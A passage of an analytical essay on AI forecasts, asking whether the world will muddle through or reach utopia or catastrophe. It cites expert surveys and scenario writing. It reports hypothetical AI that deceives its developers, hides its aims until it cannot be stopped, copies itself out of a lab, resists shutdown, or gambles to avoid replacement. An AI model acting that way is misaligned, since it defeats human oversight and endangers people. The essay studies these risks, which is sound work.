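| Powerful AI exists but few use it | 20.4% | 4% |
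| No powerful AI | 10% | 12% |
| Other | 1% | 4% |
| Total | 78% | 91.5% |

If well-being above 8 counts as utopian, and extinction or the loss of half the population counts as catastrophic, the intermediate outcomes add up to 62% for the sceptics and 29% for the worried experts. Scaling each column up to 100% would make these about 80% and 32%, but this is crude because the missing probability may not be spread evenly.

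The worried experts assign less probability to intermediate outcomes than the sceptics do, partly because they also assign almost three times as much to utopia. Someone who expects AI to transform the world within decades, for better or worse, has less reason to expect a middling result by 2100.

### Forecasts for a world before AGI

Many of the forecasts for 2040 and 2050 mostly describe worlds where AGI doesn't exist yet. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panellists when most of them would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system could cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

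The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. If it does, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Multiplying the experts' figures gives a rough probability that AGI will exist by each date. The last column is hypothetical and assumes that nearly all worlds without AGI are intermediate, and that half of the worlds with AGI reach an extreme as soon as AGI arrives.

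| Date | Chance that AGI exists | Intermediate share |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 0.8 × 25% = 20% | 90% |
| 2050 | 0.8 × 50% = 40% | 80% |
| 2065 | 0.8 × 75% = 60% | 70% |
| 2100 | 80% | 60% |

The intermediate share falls by 30 points between 2039 and 2100, although the forecaster's opinion of what AGI would do stays the same.

In a typical expert's forecast for 2040, including LEAP's forecasts of AI's importance, about four fifths of the probability is therefore on worlds without AGI. For 2050 the share is about three fifths. Many of the worlds with AGI by then will have had it for only a few years, and about 20% of the probability is on worlds that have had it for more than a decade.

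The catastrophe forecasts may also rise with the date partly because AGI becomes more likely. If AI could cause a catastrophe only in worlds with AGI, LEAP's 2% by 2050 would imply a 5% risk in those worlds, and its 5% by 2100 would imply about 6%. Most of the increase after 2050 would then come from the higher chance that AGI has arrived. This estimate is rough because the figures are separate medians and AI could cause a catastrophe before it meets the panel's definition of AGI.

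This problem affects forecasts that assume rapid progress much less. In the rapid scenario, something close to AGI already exists in 2030, roughly twenty years before the 2050 forecast date. The late arrival of AGI therefore can't explain why economists forecast growth of only 3.5% a year in that scenario.

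## The case that muddling through is most likely, and the replies

The phrase "muddling through" comes from Charles Lindblom's *The Science of "Muddling" Through* (1959), a study of how officials make policy. Lindblom imagined an administrator dealing with inflation. In theory, she could rank everything society values, from full employment to the protection of small savings, and then compare every possible policy, including abolishing markets and abolishing all controls. In practice, she would try to keep prices level, bear a few other goals in mind and ignore the rest. Officials usually consider only policies that differ slightly from the current ones, according to Texas Politics' *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation*, because comparing everything would take too long.

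Lindblom thought muddling through was often sensible. An official who takes small steps can see the results of each one and correct a mistake before it does much harm. But the method depends on mistakes being small, visible and reversible, and the arguments about AI are largely about whether mistakes with AI will be.

### Slow adoption

The best-known argument for an intermediate future is that AI changes society only when people use it, and that people and organisations take decades to reorganise around a powerful technology, however fast it improves. If both claims are true, AI's effects should arrive slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

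This is the main idea of the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products, and they expect delays at every stage. In two of their examples, described in Prospect magazine, AI systems that predict conditions such as sepsis often fail in real hospitals, and self-driving cars took longer than expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road.

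People can be slow to make even easy changes. Narayanan told the technology publisher O'Reilly that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users used reasoning models on a given day. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model nearly a year earlier.

Scott Alexander replies in *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that AI can organise its own adoption. A company that bought computers in the 1980s also needed technicians, security experts and specialist software, but a company that buys AGI could have the system do all that work, including training the staff. Alexander gives the odds below. The last three rows are counted from the arrival of the AI described in the first row.

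| Milestone | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | By 2027 | By 2034 | By 2045 |
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | Within 3 years | Within 10 years | Not given |
| AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | Within 1 year | Within 4 years | Within 10 years |
| Humans could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | Within 3 years | Within 10 years | Within 50 years |

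He estimates that the ten-year median for adoption is half the time personal computers took. He thinks regulation is the main reason adoption could take longer. But the third row matters more for his argument, because it means that superhuman AI will probably arrive while human-level AI is still spreading and institutions are still adapting to it.

The adoption of reasoning models offers some support for both sides. Their use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing a model automatically, as Narayanan and Kapoor note in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. This product change removed in one day an obstacle that had lasted for months, but the obstacle was only a menu, and a hospital's approval process will be harder to remove. Forecasters also underestimated AI revenue growth for 2025, though they were about right on test scores, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how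 AI will progress in 2026*. But paying for AI is an early stage of adoption, so revenue is weak evidence of how soon firms will reorganise around it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's position on self-improving AI has shifted somewhat. In 2025 they argued that AI couldn't reach superintelligence by improving its own design, because the main obstacles to building and using powerful systems lie outside the technology. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) still considers their framework correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as self-improvement. He doesn't expect any laboratory achievement to put everyone suddenly out of work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also take self-improvement seriously in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by leading AI agents, which suggests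 that the agents couldn't yet do open-ended research.

The two also proposed a test of their view, predicting that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests. AI has since caught up with the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. That is consistent with the prediction, but a large and lasting AI lead would refute it.

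The argument from slow adoption is more convincing about the economy than about safety. A dangerous system might copy itself out of a laboratory, or a thief might steal it, before any customer uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor treat safety separately, and believe people can keep AI under control even if its goals are wrong, which doesn't seem particularly hard to them. Anyone who doubts that can accept everything they say about slow adoption and still expect a catastrophe.

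They also do not claim that an intermediate future is more likely than not. They describe what they consider the median outcome and give no probabilities. Someone who ranked futures from worst to best and gave catastrophe 40%, an intermediate future 20% and utopia 40% would also have an intermediate median. They also decline to describe what follows the world in their essay, which would be like predicting computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Their argument is therefore a good reason to expect an intermediate future in 2035, but a much weaker reason to expect one in 2100.

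### Warnings and corrections

Another argument is that AI will frighten people before it can do irreversible damage. Weak systems will fail in alarming ways, governments and companies will respond, and the stronger systems that follow will be safer. This doesn't require a master plan, because people can learn what to fix from each failure.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described an outcome of this kind in *Success without dignity* (2023). In his story, AI companies take fairly simple precautions. They train roughly human-level systems on accurate feedback, test them for bad behaviour and have AI systems check one another's work. With some luck, this is enough to make the systems safe to use, and the companies use them to work on making their successors safe. Karnofsky thought such luck was plausible but didn't think anyone should rely on it. His story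 depends on a period when AI can help with safety research but can't yet take over.

People can react to AI without first suffering a huge disaster, as they did in 2026. The US government issued an order to Anthropic in June, and Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew a huge audience in September. But the order limited who could use existing models, which is very different from stopping a company from training a stronger one. Public attention can also lag behind the technology. The forecasters who underestimated AI revenue in 2025 overestimated how prominent AI would become as a public concern.

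One reply is that the warning may come too late or not at all. Alexander gives a 50% chance that, while humans can still stop a hostile AI, a disaster or near-disaster will frighten people as much as the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. He thinks an AI might act rashly, for example because it is clever enough to run an important system but still makes stupid mistakes. Even a rational AI might gamble on a small chance of success because it expects its developers to replace it soon.

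But people will probably give AI control of dangerous systems only after fixing its visible errors. A superintelligent AI might appear in a laboratory first, and it would be smart enough to wait. Smaller failures may not count as warnings, because a company can dismiss a car crash as an ordinary bug. The many cases in the AI Incident Database haven't produced anything like the reaction to the September 11 attacks.

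Competition can weaken the response even when the warning is clear. Alexander gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before it is too late. If the United States decided today to seek one, he thinks negotiations would have only a 15% chance of success. China has reasons to accept, since it is behind and would gain time. But either country could doubt that the other was complying, and American technology companies have strong lobbyists. A bad agreement might also make matters worse, for example by giving the lead to countries that hadn't signed it.

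Even a good pause would mostly postpone the outcome. Alexander thinks one could delay it by 20 to 50 years, yet he keeps his estimate of doom at about 20% with or without a possible pause, partly because a delayed catastrophe still counts. He also guesses that during a 30-year pause humanity would have a 5% chance of destroying itself with bioweapons, 5% with nuclear weapons and 5% through some kind of social decline. He still favours a pause, especially a short one.

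Muddling through should work fairly well against fraud, accidents and many kinds of misuse, since these produce victims who complain and failures that engineers can study. It should work worst against an AI that hides its aims until nobody can stop it. In that case, a lack of alarming incidents would be misleading, and people might be unable to recover from their first serious mistake.

### Failed predictions of doom and utopia

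Many people have predicted the end of the world or the start of a perfect one, and none of their predictions has yet come true. A simple argument for muddling through is that forecasts of AI doom and AI utopia will fail too. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, gives a more careful version. Crazy things rarely happen, so anyone who predicts the largest and fastest change in history needs very strong evidence. Alexander gives this some weight, and it is one reason he leaves a quarter of his probability for AGI arriving after 2045, though he calls his use of the principle naive.

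A long record of failure can justify a low probability, but not a negligible one. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple formula for estimating the chance that something will happen next time:

probability = (past successes + 1) ÷ (past attempts + 2)

If 20 similar predictions have all failed, the next one has a 1 in 22 chance of coming true, or about 4.5%. That is close to the 5% chance that the LEAP experts give an AI catastrophe by 2100, which most people would regard as a serious risk.

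The record is also skewed because only survivors can examine it. If 1,000 civilisations each faced three dangers, with a one-in-six chance of extinction each time, about 579 would survive all three, and historians in each of them would find that every past prediction of extinction had been wrong. Our record of survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems, though philosophers disagree about how much weaker.

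This reply defends only forecasts of extinction against the historical record. It can't explain why predictions of utopia have failed, since people would have been there to see it. It also has little force for a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, because the other 90% would remember it.

A broader objection is that people disagree about which past events resemble advanced AI. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. An intermediate future looks very likely if AI is compared with electricity or the internet. The worried experts in Rosenberg and colleagues' study instead compared it with the arrival of a more capable species, and the record of such arrivals is much worse.

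Sceptics have also made poor predictions. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker doubting in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI would improve much, shortly before it did. Expecting little change would have been a poor way to predict AI's abilities, although this doesn't show that it will be a poor way to predict AI's effects.

Williams leans towards scepticism but thinks the sceptical arguments show, at most, that the change will be slower and smaller than enthusiasts expect, not that AI is heading in a different direction. If that is right, the historical record supports a longer period between utopia and catastrophe more than a permanent one.

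### How many things must go wrong

Extreme outcomes can seem unlikely because they require a long chain of events. For AI to cause extinction, someone must build a sufficiently powerful system, its aims must be wrong, tests must miss the problem, attempts to stop it must fail, and it must then kill everyone. If each of these five steps has a 60% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Alexander makes an optimistic argument of this kind, saying that he can think of many ways for humanity to keep AI safe and that a misaligned AI would have to get past all of them.

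The reply is that several chains can lead to the same outcome. Suppose there are three independent routes to a permanent catastrophe, such as a hostile AI, a dictator with AI and a bioweapon designed by AI. If each has an 8% chance, the chance of at least one is about 22%. The steps within a chain can also be far more likely to occur together than they appear when judged separately. For example, a system capable of fooling its testers is probably also capable of resisting attempts to shut it down.

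Utopia also requires several things to go right. AI must not kill people, no dictator can take permanent control, the gains must reach nearly everyone, and people must use their new wealth well. Alexander nevertheless thinks there is a 40% chance that the world in 2100 will look like utopia to its inhabitants, and a 20% chance that it will also look like utopia to us. The gap between the two estimates includes worlds where excellent entertainment keeps everyone happy but people have lost important parts of human life.

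His other figures allow a rough estimate of the probability he gives to intermediate futures. He gives a 20% chance that the first unstoppable AIs want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he gives a 30% chance that something else permanently limits humanity's potential, which adds 24 percentage points (0.8 × 30%).

| What counts as catastrophic | Utopian to its inhabitants (40%) | Utopian to us as well (20%) |
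|---|---|---|
| Elimination only (20%) | 40% | 60% |
| Any permanent loss of potential (44%) | 16% | 36% |

These shares assume that an AI that wants to eliminate humanity succeeds, and that no world falls into both extreme categories. The second assumption is weak, because Alexander thinks most people under a dictator with unlimited wealth would probably live well. His disaster estimates also have no time limit. Still, the shares show how a forecaster who expects several routes to each extreme can give the middle a probability well under half.

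"Muddling through" is also more probable because it is a broad category. Any particular intermediate future also requires several things to happen. For example, one might require AI to stay under human control until 2100, most adults to keep their jobs, and the large democracies to survive. If each had an independent 60% chance, the probability of all three would be only about 22%. "Muddling through" has a much higher probability because it includes this future and thousands of others, some of them miserable. Adding up their probabilities is correct, but a high total doesn't make any one pleasant version likely.

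### Slow drift out of the middle

All four arguments are mainly about how a society gets into an intermediate state, not whether it can stay there. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how a world could seem to be muddling through while people slowly lose control of it.

Kulveit and colleagues start by observing that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers, who spend their wages on things they want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they can't ignore citizens completely. Culture depends on people to create it and pass it on. Voting and protest also help, but they work better when the people in power need the voters.

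AI that can do people's jobs more cheaply removes the need for people to do them. As companies replace workers, more income goes to the owners of machines, and the economy produces less for everyone else. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as is already true of some oil-rich states. AI systems may eventually write most of what people read and provide much of their companionship, so ideas could spread even if they don't benefit people.

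The three changes reinforce one another. Rich AI-run companies can pay for favourable laws and persuasive messages, and governments that fear falling behind their rivals will hesitate to slow these companies down. People may eventually be unable to influence any of these systems, or even to secure what they need to live. Kulveit and colleagues regard a permanent loss of influence on this scale as an existential catastrophe, which could happen without any AI seeking power and without a sudden disaster.

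This possibility is a problem for arguments that rely on Lindblom, because correcting small mistakes doesn't help if none of the steps looks like a mistake. An official who automates a benefits office compares the new system with the old one and finds it faster and cheaper. Thousands of similar decisions could each pass that test and still produce an overall outcome that nobody chose.

One criticism is that AI systems that truly do what people ask would also help them notice and resist the drift. Alexander suggests that people could use AI forecasters to see where their society is heading, which would make it easier to steer. He also expects politicians to offer voters a plan if unemployment rises while democracy still works. Broad ownership may help too, since many people hold shares in technology companies through their pensions. Alexander puts the chance of an AI-related underclass that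 lasts more than a generation at only 20%.

Another criticism is that somebody must still own and direct the AI systems. If the systems remain obedient, power passes from most people to a few, which is a familiar political danger with remedies such as taxes and competition law. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that competition would constrain the owners too, because a company or country that kept people in charge at a high cost could lose to one that didn't.

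The criticisms seem strongest while governments still depend on workers and voters and can share out the gains, and weaker if societies wait to do so. It is unclear how long societies have. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect workers to receive nearly half of American national income in 2050 even if AI progress is rapid. Governments would then still depend heavily on workers, so the slide that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be far from complete.

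### A quick exit

Muddling through could also end very suddenly. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own AI research, so that each generation of systems helps to build the next. In this scenario, AI advances in 2027 alone from being able to do all of a company's coding to superintelligence, while most institutions have barely begun to adapt.

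The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the company continues despite signs that its AI is deceiving it, and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, researchers switch to systems they can monitor better, and the world becomes enormously rich, though a small committee controls the AI. Neither ending leaves much room for muddling through, because institutions take years to correct their mistakes and the story's important decisions happen within months.

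When they published the scenario, the writers considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later. Alexander has said he saw only about a 20% chance that events would move as fast as the scenario describes.

Their forecasts have since moved in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they calculated that the advance from automated coding to superintelligence would run from about mid-2028 to mid-2030. Progress then sped up, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By July, their estimate of the overall pace had risen to about 75% of the scenario's.

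The largest revision came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the original story. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

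They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give it up. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows development. They published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusions.

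Kapoor and colleagues published their account of AI agents' failed research papers on the same day. The two pieces of evidence don't necessarily conflict. AI could greatly speed up coding and experiments with clear measures of success while remaining poor at choosing research questions. Progress might then accelerate for a while before coming to depend on the work people still had to do. A period that is neither utopian nor catastrophic would last much longer if that work proved hard to automate.

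Deliberately keeping the world between utopia and catastrophe would require continued enforcement. Lifland and colleagues want the AI industry to pause and governments to follow with an international agreement. But Alexander expects a complete halt to become harder to enforce over time, as better technology and methods let small groups build powerful systems beyond the reach of the United States and China. He therefore prefers a slowdown that gives researchers time to test each generation of AI. An agreement to slow down could keep the world in an intermediate state for decades if it were enforced throughout.

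In their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a mixture of their view and *AI 2027* may not be consistent, because the two rest on different ideas of how technology affects society. If their view is wrong, they expect it to be completely wrong. A reader who can't decide between the two may still end up with a moderate-looking forecast. Suppose she gives each a 50% chance of being right, and thinks the world of 2050 has a 90% chance of being intermediate if Narayanan and Kapoor are right and a 10% chance if *AI 2027* is. Her overall probability of an intermediate world is then 50%. If evidence of self-improving AI cut her confidence in Narayanan and Kapoor to 20%, that probability would fall to 26%.

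## How accurate these forecasters have been so far

Nobody can check forecasts for 2100 yet, but many of the people who make them have also forecast AI test scores, clean energy and company revenue, and some of those outcomes are now known.

### The first results from the 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published in September 2025, compares the forecasts with those outcomes. The table shows the probability each group had given to results that AI later achieved.

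| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Actual score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Actual score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Actual score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. The four results probably all reflect the same general improvement in AI models, so it is fairer to count them as closer to one surprise than to four. The olympiad result alone favours the experts by a little less than four to one. If the four results were independent, multiplying the probabilities would make the whole set about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'.

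Forecasters had underestimated AI progress before. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters predicted scores on tests including MATH. The actual scores were in the far upper tail of their predictions. Crowds sometimes overestimate progress too. On a Metaculus question by the user elifland (2022), *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* of QuALITY, the community forecast was 80.6 and the result was 69.7.

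The tournament's participants were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, but superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. So the participants weren't too cautious about technology in general. A test score measures what a system can do in a laboratory, while hydrogen prices depend on people building and paying for equipment. This pattern fits the argument that adoption lags behind invention, although two climate measures are weak evidence for it.

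Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute found a gap of only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants, small enough to be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the first formula but not the second. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen. The no-change formula would also correctly predict no AI catastrophe every year until one happened.

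### The expert panel's early record

The LEAP panel is newer, but events have already overtaken several of its forecasts. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025. One question was how likely AI was, by 2040, to solve or substantially help to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. Murphy and colleagues report that the median answer was 60%. A quarter of the experts said more than 81%, and another quarter said less than 30%.

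On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long, written in Lean so that a computer can check each step, and that independent mathematicians had verified it by the next day. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Claude's contribution therefore easily counts as substantial help. OpenAI had already released a solution to another of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September.

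The median expert was therefore right that this would probably happen, but seems to have expected it much later. If the chance were the same every year, a 60% chance by the end of 2040 would imply about a 6% chance in the first year. Most experts probably thought the later years more likely than the first, which would make the first-year chance even lower.

The panel also underestimated progress in programming. In November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the 2026 forecast was off by about three: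 14% is about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The best four models before it had solved one each, and together they had solved three different problems.

A larger test gives a similar result. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability, based on how many hours a human expert would need. (Its better-known measure requires only 50%.) The figure was 1.5 hours when LEAP opened a survey on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours, so more than four fifths of the rise that experts expected in eight months had appeared in under three weeks.

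The experts' median date for reaching eight hours was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. METR's half-the-time measure doubled about every three months between March 2024 and February 2026. At that pace, the stricter measure would go from three hours to eight in about four months.

### Forecasts made one year ahead

Some forecasters have done better. Epoch AI reviewed predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Most of them had found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. The group was unusually worried, with three quarters giving more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from machines that can do every job. Half expected such machines by 2030.

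| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning problems, where 1 is a human expert's score | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing faults in software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
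| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Even these enthusiasts underestimated revenue by almost half. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high", which it did. Many had doubted that a model could give a novice much help in making such a weapon.

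The test-score forecasts were much more accurate than the tournament's, probably because they looked one year ahead instead of three. They also came from different people, who followed AI closely. One-year accuracy couldn't be used to tell who was right about the longer run, because respondents who expected machines to match all workers by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. People who agree about next year's scores can still disagree by decades about when machines will match all workers.

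### What underestimated capability implies for outcomes

If forecasters keep underestimating AI, rapid progress is probably more likely than they think. To see how much that matters, combine two sets of forecasts. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 average probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. There is no published figure for moderate progress, so assume 5%:

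0.39 × 2% + 0.47 × 5% + 0.14 × 10% ≈ 4.5%

That is close to the 5% the panel gave with no assumption about progress, which suggests the assumed figure is reasonable. Now suppose the record of underestimates persuades someone to change the weights to 15%, 35% and 50%:

0.15 × 2% + 0.35 × 5% + 0.50 × 10% ≈ 7%

Rapid progress has become more than three times as likely, but the chance of catastrophe has risen by only 2.5 percentage points. Even if rapid progress were certain, the panel's estimates would put the chance of catastrophe at only 10%. The added risk of catastrophe therefore barely reduces the share of intermediate futures.

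The probability of utopia could change more than the probability of catastrophe, but the panel hasn't forecast it. Suppose, for illustration, that utopia has a 2% chance after slow progress, 8% after moderate and 25% after rapid. The change in the weights on these three rates of progress then raises the utopian share from 8% to about 16%, and the intermediate share falls from 87% to 77%. Utopia accounts for about 8 of those 10 percentage points, and catastrophe for the rest.

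A critic could accept the new weights and still reject the 10%. The panellists who gave it have tended to underestimate AI, and some may have pictured systems that improve quickly until 2030 and then level off, and so judged the danger of a weaker technology than the critic expects. The 10% also counts only deaths, so it excludes a permanent loss of control that leaves most people alive. If the critic thinks the chance of catastrophe after rapid progress is 40%, the total is about 9% with the economists' weights and 22% with the revised ones, so the choice of weights then matters a good deal. A sceptic who thinks all three of the panel's figures are ten times too high gets 0.7% even with the revised weights.

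The tournament results give some reason to side with the AI experts, who were more worried than the superforecasters. The experts made smaller errors about AI capability and put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, against the superforecasters' 2.13%. Weighting both groups equally gives about 7%. Weighting the experts four to one, which the olympiad result roughly supports, raises this to 10%.

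But this inference depends on accuracy about test scores being evidence of accuracy about danger, and the institute found no link between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-term risk. Those questions also covered climate, weapons and energy, so they are an imprecise test of judgement about AI. Only a modest shift towards the experts' views seems justified.

Results from the next few years may not bring the two camps much closer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's later debate between AI sceptics and worried experts, participants looked for the questions resolving by 2030 that would change their minds the most. The institute expects the answer to one of the best questions they found to narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by about one percentage point. The groups mostly disagree about what very capable AI would do, and another olympiad medal would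 provide little evidence about that.

### Very small probabilities

When the probability is tiny, the wording of a question can matter more than any of this. In a survey of the public that Karger described to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, showing people the odds of some rare events cut their median estimate of AI extinction from 2% to one in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. For a population of eight billion, that lowers the expected deaths from 160 million to about 270, which would greatly change how much a government could justify spending on safety.

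One problem is that people tend to answer in whole percentages. Someone who believes the chance is one in 10,000 has to choose between 0% and 1%, and 1% is a hundred times higher than what they believe. Giving people a list of rare events avoids this problem, but the events listed can influence their answers. Neither format reveals a "true" belief, and many people may not have one that precise.

Larger probabilities are more reliable than very small ones. AI researchers' mean estimates of disaster varied by a factor of about two, from 9% to 19.4%, depending on the question. A forecast of several per cent is therefore rough but usable, while one far below 1% could be wrong by orders of magnitude. It would take tens of thousands of comparable questions to check whether the tournament superforecasters' 0.01% forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2030 is accurate.

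### Why century-long forecasts have no track record

Crowds have a good record on ordinary questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. Events happened at about the rates the crowds had forecast, although the crowds showed a consistent bias in some of the most consequential areas. The forecasts were made hours to years in advance, not generations.

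The tournament that first identified superforecasters ran from 2011 to 2015, so the oldest of these records covers about 15 years. A comparable record for forecasts 75 years ahead would need a large set of numerical predictions from around 1950. Conditional forecasts are even harder to check. If progress to 2030 is slow, nobody will be able to score the panel's 10% forecast, which is conditional on rapid progress.

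Waiting until 2100 wouldn't do much to settle which group is more accurate either. The superforecasters gave about a 98% chance that the century would pass without an AI catastrophe, and the AI experts gave 88%. If no catastrophe happens, the result would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 1.11 to 1. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 28 such centuries in a row, each with a fresh pair of forecasts like these. A catastrophe would be stronger evidence, favouring the experts by nearly six to one.

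The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. Others cover the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and software's share of the American economy. The institute hopes to learn whether people who forecast well over five to eight years view existential risk differently from those who don't.
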